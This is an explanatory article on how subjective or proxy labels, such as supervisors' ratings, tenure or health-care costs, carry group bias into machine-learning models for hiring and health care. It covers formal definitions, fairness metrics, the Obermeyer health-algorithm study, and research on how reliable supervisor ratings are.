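# How Subjective Labels Such as "Good Employee" Teach Bias to Machine-Learning Models

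## What a label is, and how "good employee" becomes one

In supervised learning, a type of machine learning, a computer program works out a rule from examples that each come with an answer, called a label. Developers use it to build spam filters from emails that people have marked as spam, and to build software that scores job applicants from the records of past employees. A label can record a fact, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan, or an opinion, such as a manager's view that someone is a good employee. A model trained on opinions learns to predict those opinions, along with any prejudice that went into them. Researchers use the term label bias when labels are wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one social group than for another.

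A company that wants help sorting applications for a sales job might gather the records of a thousand current and former employees. Each record contains details such as the person's degree, previous jobs, test scores, and perhaps the text of their original application. These inputs are called features. Someone then gives each record a label, either "good" or "not good". During training, an algorithm gives each feature a weight, compares the resulting predictions with the labels, and adjusts the weights until the predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The finished rule is the model. A new applicant has features but no label, so the model supplies a score, which is in effect an estimate of how likely that person would have been to be labeled "good".

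That procedure doesn't define "good." The quantity a model predicts is its target variable, and each label is one recorded value of it. The target variable stands in for the quality the employer cares about, which social scientists call a construct. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought this vocabulary into the study of algorithms. People can't directly observe a construct such as socioeconomic status or teacher effectiveness, so they infer it from things they can observe, and every such inference rests on assumptions. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (Jacobs, 2021) gives an example from hiring and promotion, in which a developer measures "employee quality" by past salary, and past salary by average pay over the last three years. Each step looks harmless, but together they build existing pay gaps between men and women, and between racial groups,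 into the definition of quality.

### Many meanings of "good"

The best-known account of how "good employee" becomes a label comes from Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst's testimony to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015) explains that employers want "good" candidates or "standout" employees, but a computer can't search for either until someone defines the word as a specific, measurable property. The 2014 draft of their law-review article, *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, lists higher sales, shorter production time and longer tenure among the possible definitions. An employer could also use grades from annual reviews, which are meant to summarize a person's whole performance, but the model would then learn any inconsistencies in the reviewers' grading. Another piece of testimony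 to the EEOC adds "culture fit", a highly subjective label, to the possible definitions of job success.

Reasonable people will disagree about which definition is right, and each one can affect the groups that discrimination law protects differently. Suppose an employer defines a good employee as one who stays a long time. The testimony describes Evolv, a company that built software to predict which workers would quit and found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors. Because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, that distance is also a group-revealing feature, an input from which someone could guess an applicant's race. Evolv stopped using it, but Barocas and Selbst noted that other companies did not. An employer who had defined "good" by sales figures would have had much less reason to look at commutes.

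A model can affect groups unequally even when its labels are accurate. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, distinguish such effects from errors in the labels. The quality an employer chooses to predict may be more common in some groups than in others. The labels can then be perfectly accurate, and the argument is about whether the employer needs that quality or could pick another that serves the business as well and excludes fewer people. The available features may also predict the quality less well for some groups than for others. Label bias is a separate problem, in which people have the quality but the records capture it less accurately for some of them because of who they are.

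Barocas and Selbst trace that inaccuracy to the way a model learns by example. If an employer has consistently rejected applicants with degrees from women's colleges or historically black colleges, a model trained on those decisions may learn to reject them too. If managers have marked down disabled workers who performed as well as their colleagues, a model will learn from the records that disabled workers perform worse. The model has no other source to check its examples against. As Barocas and Selbst write, "The computer necessarily takes its training examples as ground truth."

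Developers usually test a model on records they held back from training, but the same managers labelled both sets. A high test score therefore shows that the model predicts the managers' labels well. Passi and Barocas point out that when the same process has mislabelled both sets, developers can't tell from the test when the model is wrong.

Under Title VII, the US statute on employment discrimination, an employer can defend a hiring practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group by showing that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Federal guidelines accept statistical evidence that the practice predicts important elements of job performance. But if the employer measures performance with the biased label itself, a model trained on that label will appear to meet this standard. Barocas and Selbst (2014), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, published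 in the *California Law Review* in 2016, concluded that the statute would appear to permit such models unless someone had a practical way to show that the correlations were spurious. They did not want employers to abandon the technology, and told the EEOC that formal rules leave less room for one recruiter's prejudice.

The hardest case in the testimony is in a footnote. Suppose a workplace is hostile to women, and the hostility makes the women there sell less. Their supervisors record the sales figures honestly. Are the labels biased?

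### A definition, and what it depends on

The answer turns on what the labels are supposed to measure. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, make this explicit. Write Y* for the true label, the value that the construct of interest would give each person, and Y for the observed label, the value in the records. Write G for group membership. The labels show bias, on their definition, when the mismatch between Y and Y* is systematic and differs between groups. As a formula, there is some group g for which

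P(Y = Y* | G = g) ≠ P(Y = Y* | G ≠ g)

The left side is the probability that a label is correct for a member of the group, and the right side is the probability that a label is correct for someone outside it.

In an invented example, a firm employs 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group is truly good at the job. The base rate, the share of a group that is positive, is therefore 50% for both. Supervisors mark all 50 good men as "good" but only 40 of the 50 good women, and they correctly mark everyone else "not good". The labels are right for 100% of the men and 90% of the women, so the labels are biased under the formula. The flip rate, the share of a group's truly positive cases that the records show as negative, is zero for men and 20% for women.

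The formula is a little less precise than the words around it, because it compares only the overall share of correct labels in each group. If the same supervisors also marked ten mediocre men as "good", the labels would be right for 90% of each sex and the two sides of the formula would be equal, although every error would favour men. The formula can also indicate bias when supervisors treat equally good workers alike. If they overlook one good worker in five regardless of sex, and half the men but only a quarter of the women are good, the labels will be right for 90% of men and 95% of women. *Bias-Aware Mislabeling Detection via Decoupled Confident Learning* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2025), a later paper by the same team, avoids both problems by saying that under label bias, the chance of a wrong label depends on a person's group as well as on the true label. In practice, that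 means comparing error rates between groups separately for good workers and for poor ones.

Either way, the definition includes Y*, which no personnel file records. Li and colleagues conclude that nobody can establish label bias from the data alone, because someone first has to say what the label is meant to capture. Their example is a dataset from the 1994 US census, in which about a third of the men and a tenth of the women earned more than $50,000 a year. The dataset is sound as a record of income. But if a developer treats income as a measure of skill, or of what a person deserves to earn, the same entries become biased labels, because they also reflect lower wages for women and unpaid work at home.

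The same reasoning applies to the hostile workplace. Honestly recorded sales figures accurately measure how much each person sold there. But they understate how much the women would sell in a workplace that treated them decently, which is arguably what an employer should want to know about a new applicant. If that is the construct, the labels are biased, and checking the arithmetic in the sales ledger would not reveal it.

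Label bias differs from ordinary error, and Jacobs and Wallach illustrate the difference with height. A ruler held at a slight angle gives a reading equal to the true height plus an error. If the errors fall evenly on both sides of zero, the average of many readings converges on the true height. The heights people report on dating websites have a different kind of error. Both sexes exaggerate, but men do so more often and by more, so the errors follow gender and collecting more profiles does not average them away. A supervisor who occasionally ticks the wrong box makes the first kind of error, while one who consistently underrates women makes the second. Much of the technical work on finding mislabelled data starts from a 1988 model by Dana Angluin and Philip Laird, in which the chance of an error depends only on the true class of the example. Li and colleagues call that assumption reasonable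 for many datasets, but it excludes label bias, where the chance of an error also depends on a trait such as gender.

### Three ways for bias to enter a label

Li and colleagues distinguish three sources. One is a construct gap, which occurs when the recorded quantity is conceptually different from the quality wanted. A university that wants to admit "successful" students may train a model on grade averages, which leave out much of what success could mean and may favour some groups over others. Hospitals had the same problem when they used the cost of a patient's care as a measure of the patient's need.

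Label measurement bias occurs when a label targets the right concept but the instrument measures it inaccurately. A pulse oximeter, the clip on a patient's finger, is meant to measure blood oxygen, which is what doctors want to know, but it reads too high more often on darker skin. In the study that Li and colleagues cite, it missed dangerously low oxygen roughly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. A model trained on those readings has the right target variable, but the errors in its labels differ by skin color.

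Human labelling bias comes from the people who assign the labels. Members of a hiring committee often disagree about whether a candidate is qualified, but disagreement alone is weak evidence of bias, since they may value different things. Judgements are biased when they systematically disfavour a group, and the people making them may not notice. In an experiment on image search by Jahna Otterbacher and colleagues, participants who scored higher on a standard questionnaire for sexism were less likely to recognise and report gender bias in the results.

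These sources can combine, and promotion is the most important example for employment. An employer who wants to find people with skill or potential might label past employees by whether they were promoted. This creates a construct gap because promotion depends on more than skill. A capable engineer in a department with no vacancies, for example, stays where she is. Managers also decide whom to promote, so their prejudices enter the label too. Fixing one fault leaves the other in place. Perfectly fair managers would still promote people according to vacancies, and an employer who replaced promotion with managers' direct ratings of skill would close most of the gap but keep the managers' prejudice.

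### Measuring whether a model treats groups alike

To judge how biased labels affect a model, researchers need to measure how it treats different groups. There are dozens of such measures, and three recur in work on labels. Here, Ŷ = 1 means the model accepts an applicant, S is the score it gives, and a and b are two groups.

Demographic parity holds when the model accepts the same share of each group:

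P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b)

The equal-opportunity gap looks only at people who deserve a yes. It is the difference between groups in the share of positive cases that the model accepts:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = b)

Calibration concerns the scores. It holds when people with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their group:

E[Y | S = s, G = a] = E[Y | S = s, G = b] for every score s

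The results of the last two formulas depend heavily on whether Y is the observed or the true label. In the earlier example, a firm has 50 good men and 50 good women, and its supervisors overlook ten of the women but make no other mistakes. A model could reproduce their marks perfectly by giving a score of 1 to everyone they called "good" and 0 to everyone else, and then accept everyone with a score of 1.

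| | Checked against supervisors' marks (Y) | Checked against true performance (Y*) |
|---|---|---|
| Good men accepted | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Good women accepted | 40 of 40 | 40 of 50 |
| Equal-opportunity gap | 0 points | 20 points |
| Good men among rejected men | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Good women among rejected women | 0 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The model has no equal-opportunity gap and perfect calibration when measured against the supervisors' marks. But it rejects a fifth of the women whose true performance is good, and a score of 0 corresponds to different true performance for women and men.

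Demographic parity does not use labels, so biased labels cannot hide a failure to meet it. The model accepts 50% of the men and 40% of the women whichever column of labels one reads. This makes demographic parity useful as a safeguard when nobody trusts the labels, but it also ignores who is qualified. In this firm, equal shares of men and women are qualified, so equal acceptance rates would be a sensible target. Where one group has a larger share of qualified applicants, requiring equal acceptance rates can penalise qualified applicants from that group. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) raise this drawback against one common method of correction in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*. An employer with only biased labels cannot easily tell whether the share of qualified applicants differs between groups.

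## Proxy labels: predicting what is easy to record

Employers keep payroll records, sales figures and leaving dates to run the business, but nobody has a measurement of how good each person is at the job. A developer who needs labels therefore tends to treat an outcome already on file as if it were that measurement. Researchers call such an outcome a proxy label, and using one creates the construct gap that Li and colleagues describe.

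Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care about how they decided what to predict. Measurement textbooks start from a concept, design a test for it, and only then collect data. The interviewees mostly worked the other way round. They started from the data they had, tried a target, looked at the results, and often tried another. They wanted the target to capture the concept, but they also wanted it to be predictable, simple, cheap and usable at other sites, and they were more willing to compromise on the concept than on predictability. One of them used a fixed cut-off of 0.7 on a standard accuracy measure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, to decide whether a project should go ahead. Another set out to predict the heart complications of diabetes, found them hard to predict, and switched to kidney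 complications, which were closely tied to the test results he had. (He was demonstrating a method, and said he would have worried more about the switch in a clinic.)

None of the fifteen worked in hiring, but hiring has the same shortage of data. In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019) note that many companies have no comprehensive records of employee performance, so a developer may have to make do with whatever the client can supply.

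### The usual substitutes for "good employee"

Tenure appeals to employers because replacing staff is expensive and the payroll system already holds the dates. But people also leave because of how an employer treats them, for example when a colleague harasses them or a manager refuses flexible hours after a birth. If that happens mostly to women, a model trained on tenure will predict that women leave sooner and rank them lower. Timing can also bias the labels. Suppose a warehouse began hiring women two years ago, and a developer defines a good employee as one who has stayed for three years. No woman there can yet have a positive label, however well she works. Leaving out everyone hired in the past three years would remove all the women from the data.

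Sales figures look more objective than a label such as "good employee", and for some jobs they are close to what the employer wants. But they also depend on the territory, shifts and accounts that a manager assigns, and on customers' prejudices. An employer can adjust for territory, but it has no record of which customers would rather buy from a man.

An employee's current pay partly reflects old decisions, such as their starting salary. If two equally good people start on $50,000 and $45,000 and both get a 3% raise every year, the gap between them grows from $5,000 to about $6,700 in ten years. Promotion is also a flawed label, because it depends on vacancies and managers' choices and often moves people into a different kind of work. An excellent nurse who turns down a supervisor's post because she can't work the hours looks in the data like a nurse who wasn't good enough to be promoted.

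Some employers identify their top performers instead of defining good performance. Good & Co., one of the vendors that Raghavan and colleagues reviewed, invited clients to "[r]eplicate your top performers". Whoever picks the top performers then supplies the labels. If nine of the ten top performers are men, but only half of the staff they are compared with are, anything more common among men, such as a particular sport or degree subject, will help a model distinguish the two groups, whether or not it is relevant to the work. Raghavan and colleagues argue that, for all these targets, a model that learns success from current employees tends to favour applicants who resemble them.

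### What vendors of hiring tests predict

To find out which targets companies used, Raghavan and colleagues narrowed a list of 322 recruitment-technology companies to 19 that sold algorithmic tests for screening applicants and described them on English-language websites. In April 2019 they read everything those companies had published there. Fifteen offered customizable tests, and eight of these built them from data on the client's past and current employees. Vendors generally let the client choose what to predict, and the choices included performance reviews, sales numbers and retention time.

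Other vendors scored applicants on traits such as grit, leadership or teamwork, sometimes combining the scores into a single measure of "fit". This avoids using the client's biased records, but grit is itself a construct, so a vendor can only check a grit score against another psychological test. Different tests of the same trait don't agree perfectly.

The websites rarely explained whether or how vendors had validated their models. Seven discussed legal compliance or unequal effects on protected groups. Those that made concrete claims relied on the four-fifths rule, a US guideline under which an employer may be at legal risk if one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's. When HireVue and pymetrics found such a gap, they removed features that correlated strongly with the protected trait or gave them less weight. Like demographic parity, the four-fifths rule uses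 no labels, but a model that passes still ranks people by the label it learned. The federal guidelines require an employer to validate a test only if it has a disparate impact. Raghavan and colleagues point out that passing therefore also removes the legal need to show that the test predicts anything worthwhile. Their evidence comes from public websites, so it doesn't cover what vendors did in private.

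Some hiring models are still trained to predict retention. *Learning about Markets from Models* (2026) uses data from a hiring platform in Mexico whose clients include a multinational consumer-goods company, hiring for warehouse and delivery work, and a multinational coffeehouse chain. For each firm, the researchers trained a model to predict retention from the platform's psychometric test, and compared how the models scored the same applications. The training records date from before the firms used the test for screening, so test scores had not yet affected who was hired, though the firms' other hiring decisions had. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) lists retention prediction among the commercial tools for assessing applicants, along with personality prediction, games and video analysis. Employers often combine parts from several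 vendors, which makes it hard to trace a bias to its source.

### Health costs in place of illness

Outsiders can seldom compare a hiring model's target with a better measure of what it is meant to capture, so the clearest evidence on proxy labels comes from health care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained a commercial model's scores, inputs and target, along with the medical records of the people it scored. *Against Predictive Optimization* identifies the model as Optum's ImpactPro. By industry estimates, companies apply tools of this type to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

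Hospitals and insurers used the model to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. They assumed patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. At the large academic hospital in the study, patients who scored at or above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. The sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015.

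The researchers counted each patient's active chronic conditions and compared people with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions and white patients 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure, and higher cholesterol.

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection to see how many places Black patients had lost because of this. They took a white patient just above a cut-off and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient was sicker. They repeated this until the patients on either side were equally ill. The Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses recorded during the year the model's predictions covered, which nobody choosing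 patients in advance would have known. The 46.5% figure is therefore better evidence of the size of the disparity than of what a replacement model could achieve.

The model's inputs were the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medication and detailed costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The scores were well calibrated for cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, and in the top 5% of scores, they cost $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who had only the cost data would have found little to object to.

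Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients. Every patient in the study had insurance, but poor transport, inflexible jobs or a lack of childcare can still keep poor people from care. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite evidence that Black patients trust the health system less and that doctors treat them differently. Whatever the causes, less spending meant a lower label, so a model that predicted spending accurately would necessarily underrate Black patients' illness. Comparing average costs would have hidden this gap. Black patients in the sample cost more than white patients overall, $8,442 against $7,540, because they were considerably sicker.

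### The same data with different labels

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, again without race, that differed only in the label. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile, using records held back from training.

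| Label used for training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Patients who were Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

By the usual standards, the three models are similar, and a developer could have defended any of them. Each finds a small group of patients who account for a large part of the costs and illness, and each does best on the outcome it was trained to predict. Yet the share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubles from the first row to the last. By choosing the model trained on chronic conditions, the hospital would have lost some accuracy in predicting total cost, but that model was almost as good as the cost model at finding avoidable costs, which are closer to what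 these programmes try to prevent.

Doctors had the final say for many patients but corrected the scores only slightly. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among people with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, while choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have produced 29.2%.

The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the inputs and training method but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the paper appeared, the researchers were working unpaid with the manufacturer on a version for a future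 release.

Later work shows what could have happened if the manufacturer had tried to repair the scores without questioning the label. In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) used a synthetic dataset that Obermeyer's team had released for reproducing its findings. They trained a model to predict cost without using race and found that, at the same score, white patients had higher costs and Black patients had more chronic conditions. A developer who trusted cost as the label would try to fix the cost gap. Adding race to the inputs did fix it, and at the 55th percentile the two groups had the same costs. But the gap in chronic conditions widened, because the model could now learn directly that the health system spends less on Black patients.

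### Why better prediction doesn't help

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, generalise from cases like this one. They argue that an algorithm trained on a mismeasured proxy can reproduce racial bias and spread it at scale, and that this mechanism is harder to detect than other sources of algorithmic bias. A little algebra shows why. Write the recorded outcome as the true one plus an error, Y = Y* + Δ, and write X for a person's features. The best possible prediction of the recorded outcome is then

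E[Y | X] = E[Y* | X] + E[Δ | X]

where E[· | X] means the average among people with those features. More data and a stronger algorithm bring a model closer to the left side of the equation. They do nothing to the last term, which belongs to the label. In the health example, Y* could be what a patient's care would cost if everyone received the care they needed. Δ is then negative for people who go without, and it is more negative on average for Black patients. Leaving out race doesn't remove the error, because other features carry it. Someone who struggled to see a doctor last year has low past costs, and probably faces the same obstacles this year.

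The problem extends well beyond medicine. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues write in *The Inversion Problem* (2023) that algorithms applied to human behaviour "often predict one thing while hoping for another".

In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) use causal diagrams, which show with arrows what influences what, to distinguish five ways a target can go wrong. One is outcome measurement error, which can affect any label. If a company hires sales staff with a model trained on first-year sales, this error occurs when those sales differ systematically from ability, perhaps because women get the poorer territories. The other four arise when the decision that the model informs also changes the outcome or determines who has one, as hiring does.

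Selective labels arise because applicants whom the company turned away have no sales to record. Selection bias makes this worse if past recruiters favoured certain kinds of people, since the records then contain few examples of everyone else. Confounding occurs when something missing from the records influenced both the decision and the result. If interviewers hired applicants with weak CVs only when they were unusually charming, and charm helps people sell, the model will learn from weak CVs followed by strong sales and overrate the next weak CV it scores. Finally, intervention effects can hide the outcome a company needs to predict. To decide which recruits need a mentor, it has to predict how each would do without one, but the records of past recruits who had a mentor show only how they did with one.

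Guerdan and Wu's team recommend treating model development as two steps. In the measurement step, a developer decides how to estimate the true target, Y*, from the available records. In the prediction step, a model learns to predict that estimate from the features. Ordinary testing on held-back records covers only the prediction step. Every predictive model includes a measurement step, but developers often leave it implicit. The team lists five published methods that combine human and machine decisions and assume the proxy is the same as the true target.

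They also recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment from Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues. The test is to imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly, then list the worries that remain. An employer who could predict perfectly who will still be there in two years would not know whether the people who leave are bad at the job or driven out by the company.

### Choosing a better target

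Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that "label biases are fixable", and that fixing them depends more on knowledge of the field than on a new statistical technique. Someone has to work out what the decision is for, find records that better reflect that purpose, and compare the resulting models. In their hospital experiment, they did this with existing data.

Sometimes the comparison shows that a project should stop. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes a hospital model that predicted how long patients would stay, so that case managers could focus on those who might go home soon. The model learned that people from less affluent postcodes tend to stay longer, and would have directed case managers away from them. The developers abandoned it before anyone used it.

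When several outcomes are recorded, a developer can train a model on one and test it on the others. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues call this outcome cross-validation, and treat good performance across the outcomes as evidence for the chosen target. A developer can also combine outcomes into one label, as the manufacturer did with health and cost, but combined targets are often hard to keep. One data scientist whom Guerdan and Saxena's team interviewed had built a measure of student "engagement" from several outcomes, but dropped it because engineers and product managers distrusted the measure when it contradicted them. Another data scientist gave up a more elaborate essay-scoring target because it made the software unreliable.

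A combined label also brings its own assumptions. A third interviewee wanted to measure students' work ethic and defined it as the difference between their actual grades and the grades that their test scores predicted. The measure had some support, since it correlated with who later stayed in college and graduated. But it will make a group look lazy if teachers grade its members too harshly, and unusually hard-working if the tests understate what they know.

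Even the better label in the health study, the count of chronic conditions, has errors. Patients generally need to see a doctor before a chronic condition appears in their records, so the count could miss illness in people who get too little care. If so, it understates how sick Black patients were, and the true disparity was larger than Obermeyer and colleagues reported. They acknowledge that health has no single, precise measure. Mhasawade and colleagues treat the count as unbiased in their analysis, and say that their approach needs at least one unbiased proxy to expose a biased one. They leave open how to identify a biased proxy without an unbiased one.

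An employer usually has less to check its records against than the hospital, which could compare its invoices with blood tests. Raghavan and colleagues doubt that anyone can even define an objective measure of a good employee, let alone collect it. Using several imperfect measures helps most when their errors are unrelated. Latent class analysis, an established statistical method for combining proxies, requires that once the true value is known, one proxy gives no further information about another. A hostile workplace violates this condition because it can lower women's sales, shorten their tenure and hold back their promotions all at once. A model trained on any one of those outcomes would then predict the others well, and an average of all three would still underrate the women.

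## Supervisors' ratings as labels

An employer who distrusts tenure and sales figures can ask supervisors for their opinion instead. Vendors of hiring tests include performance reviews among the targets their clients can choose. These reviews narrow the construct gap because they come closer to measuring how well each person does the whole job, which is what the employer wants to know. But the label then depends on what one supervisor saw, remembered, and had reason to write down.

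### From the work to the number on file

Bias can enter a rating before the supervisor has formed any opinion, because employees don't all get the same work. Bircan, Friebel and Stahl, in *Gender Promotion Gaps in Knowledge Work*, combined a financial institution's personnel records with data on more than 10,000 investment projects. Women there won fewer promotions than men early in their careers, and who got to lead project teams was a crucial part of the explanation. A supervisor who rates a project leader above a team member may be describing their achievements accurately, but whoever assigned the projects had already limited what each of them could achieve.

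Supervisors also see only part of the work, and they forget some of what they saw. A manager who fills in annual reviews in January has to recall twelve months of work, and last week's mistake comes to mind more easily than a success in March. The people she talks to most also come to mind more easily. *“Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2022) cites research suggesting that women have fewer chances to network at work, benefit less from their connections, and push less for their own advancement.

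The supervisor then has to turn those memories into a score, often without knowing what the score should mean. Many large companies use a "Nine Box" grid, on which a supervisor gives each employee a 1, 2 or 3 for current performance and another for future potential. Practitioners' guides loosely define potential as the capacity to grow and contribute, and companies have not agreed on a more precise definition. People who assign these ratings told Yarnall and Lucy in interviews that they considered them highly subjective.

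Without a clear standard, a supervisor may compare employees with her own idea of a leader, and many people associate leadership with traits they also associate with men. Benson and colleagues describe an experiment by Player and colleagues in which participants predicted more leadership potential for male applicants than for women with otherwise identical CVs.

Supervisors' own interests can also distort their ratings. A manager who gives her best worker a high potential rating may lose him to another department. Benson, Li and Shue (2025), in their *Supplemental Appendix for “Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap*, tested for this at a large retailer. In business units where promoted employees always stayed with the same manager, potential ratings were about 0.3 points higher on the three-point scale than in units where they never did, and women's disadvantage in potential ratings was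 0.05 points rather than 0.11. The units may have differed in other ways, but the pattern is consistent with some managers underrating good workers to keep them. Managers could also inflate ratings. McKay and McDaniel (2006), in *A Reexamination of Black–White Mean Differences in Work Performance*, mention the possibility that supervisors rate Black workers generously to avoid legal scrutiny.

Finally, management may change the score. At the retailer, supervisors' ratings went to a district meeting that could adjust them so that everyone applied similar standards. The company says that such changes were rare, but the researchers saw only the final ratings, so they couldn't check which ones the meetings had raised or lowered. One of the nine boxes, for low performance and high potential, didn't record a judgement, because the company automatically put new hires there. Benson and colleagues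 left those records out. A developer who didn't know about the rule would train a model on these automatic placements as if they were supervisors' judgements.

### How far two supervisors agree

Psychologists estimate the noise in ratings by having two supervisors rate the same workers and correlating their scores. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement about who is better and by how much, and 0 means that one supervisor's scores don't help predict the other's. In *Comparative Analysis of the Reliability of Job Performance Ratings*, Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996) found an average correlation of 0.52 between supervisors' ratings of overall job performance, and a lower one between co-workers' ratings.

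In the usual statistical model, each rating is the sum of a part that supervisors share and a part peculiar to one supervisor on one occasion. The correlation is the shared part's portion of the variance:

r = Var(shared) / [Var(shared) + Var(peculiar)]

When two supervisors' ratings correlate at 0.52, nearly half of the variation in ratings depends on who did the rating and when. Suppose each supervisor labels their top-rated half of a large staff "good". If their scores follow bell curves, they will give the same label to about 67% of the employees, compared with 50% if they assigned the labels at random.

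Supervisors agree more with their own earlier ratings of a worker than with a colleague's, so testing labels by having one supervisor rate the same workers twice makes the labels look more reliable than they are. Viswesvaran and colleagues warned researchers against using the consistency of a single supervisor's ratings to correct for error in ratings.

Psychologists have argued about the figure ever since. LeBreton, Scherer and James complained in 2014 that it seemed too low. Shen (2014) defended it, noting that it rested on 40 samples and 14,650 people and that anyone could test it. Zhou, Sackett and colleagues tested it in 2024 with 132 samples and a method that keeps a few large studies from dominating the average. They found a correlation of 0.65, with less agreement about managers (0.57) than about other workers (0.68). Their estimate is probably better, but it raises the share of matching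 labels in the example only to about 73%. *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability* traces complaints about unreliable ratings back to 1920. It adds that supervisors' scores differ little from one aspect of performance to another, so a form with ten questions may hold much less than ten times the information of a form with one.

An employer can reduce this kind of noise by averaging. If k supervisors rate each worker independently, the reliability of their average is

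r_k = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

If one supervisor's ratings have a reliability of 0.52, averaging the ratings of two supervisors raises it to 0.68, and averaging four raises it to 0.81. But few workers have four supervisors who know their work, and averaging doesn't remove a prejudice that all four share. Low agreement between supervisors doesn't prove that the labels are biased, because the errors may affect every group equally.

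### Racial gaps in ratings and in other measures

To find out whether the errors fall evenly, researchers have compared the average ratings of different groups, most often Black and white workers in the United States. They express the gap as d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. McKay and McDaniel pooled 572 results covering about 110,000 workers and found a d of 0.27 in favour of white workers. Roth, Huffcutt and Bobko (2003), in *Ethnic group differences in measures of job performance*, had found the same gap using less data.

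A seemingly small gap like this one grows when an employer turns scores into labels. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. If the employer labels everyone above the white median "good", 50% of white workers and 39% of Black workers get the label. If the cutoff is raised so that only 10% of white workers get the label, about 6% of Black workers do. In both cases, the rate for Black workers is less than four-fifths of the rate for white workers, which US regulators treat as a warning sign.

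In McKay and McDaniel's data, the gap was only slightly smaller in measures that don't rely on supervisors' judgement. If supervisors' prejudice had created the gap, we would expect it to shrink more.

| Measure of performance | Gap (d), positive if white workers score higher | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| All supervisors' ratings | 0.28 | 510 |
| All objective measures | 0.22 | 62 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.53 | 9 |
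| Work samples (set tasks) | 0.42 | 23 |
| Overall job performance | 0.35 | 302 |
| Absence and lost time | 0.09 | 20 |
| Accidents | −0.06 | 6 |

Other reviews disagree about whether the racial gap is larger in ratings or in objective measures. Ford and colleagues, in 1986, found almost identical gaps (0.20 in ratings and 0.21 in objective measures). Chung-Yan and Cronshaw, in 2002, found a much larger gap in ratings (0.30) than in objective measures (0.12). Roth and colleagues found a larger gap in objective measures for several kinds of performance. For quantity of work, the gap was 0.32 in objective records and 0.09 in ratings, though each figure came from only a handful of studies. An earlier analysis by Waldman and Avolio found that racial differences in ratings largely disappeared among workers with similar cognitive test scores, education and experience. In six samples that McKay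 and McDaniel found on dismissals, employers fired Black workers less often than white ones.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that supervisors simply invent the racial gap, but they are weaker evidence that ratings are fair. Researchers disagree in large part because they compared different things. A job knowledge test is objective, but it measures something other than a supervisor's view of how someone works. McKay and McDaniel found that the kind of performance measured mattered far more than whether a supervisor had judged it.

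Noise complicates the comparison further, because it spreads scores out and so makes d smaller. The observed gap is roughly the real gap multiplied by the square root of the measure's reliability. If the real gap were 0.40, an objective measure with a reliability of 0.8 would show 0.36, and a rating with a reliability of 0.52 would show 0.29. Supervisors would seem to have been generous to Black workers when they had only been inconsistent. McKay and McDaniel corrected for this using assumed reliabilities, and the gap rose to 0.40 in ratings and 0.27 in objective measures. The correction makes ratings look worse, but its size depends on the assumed reliabilities.

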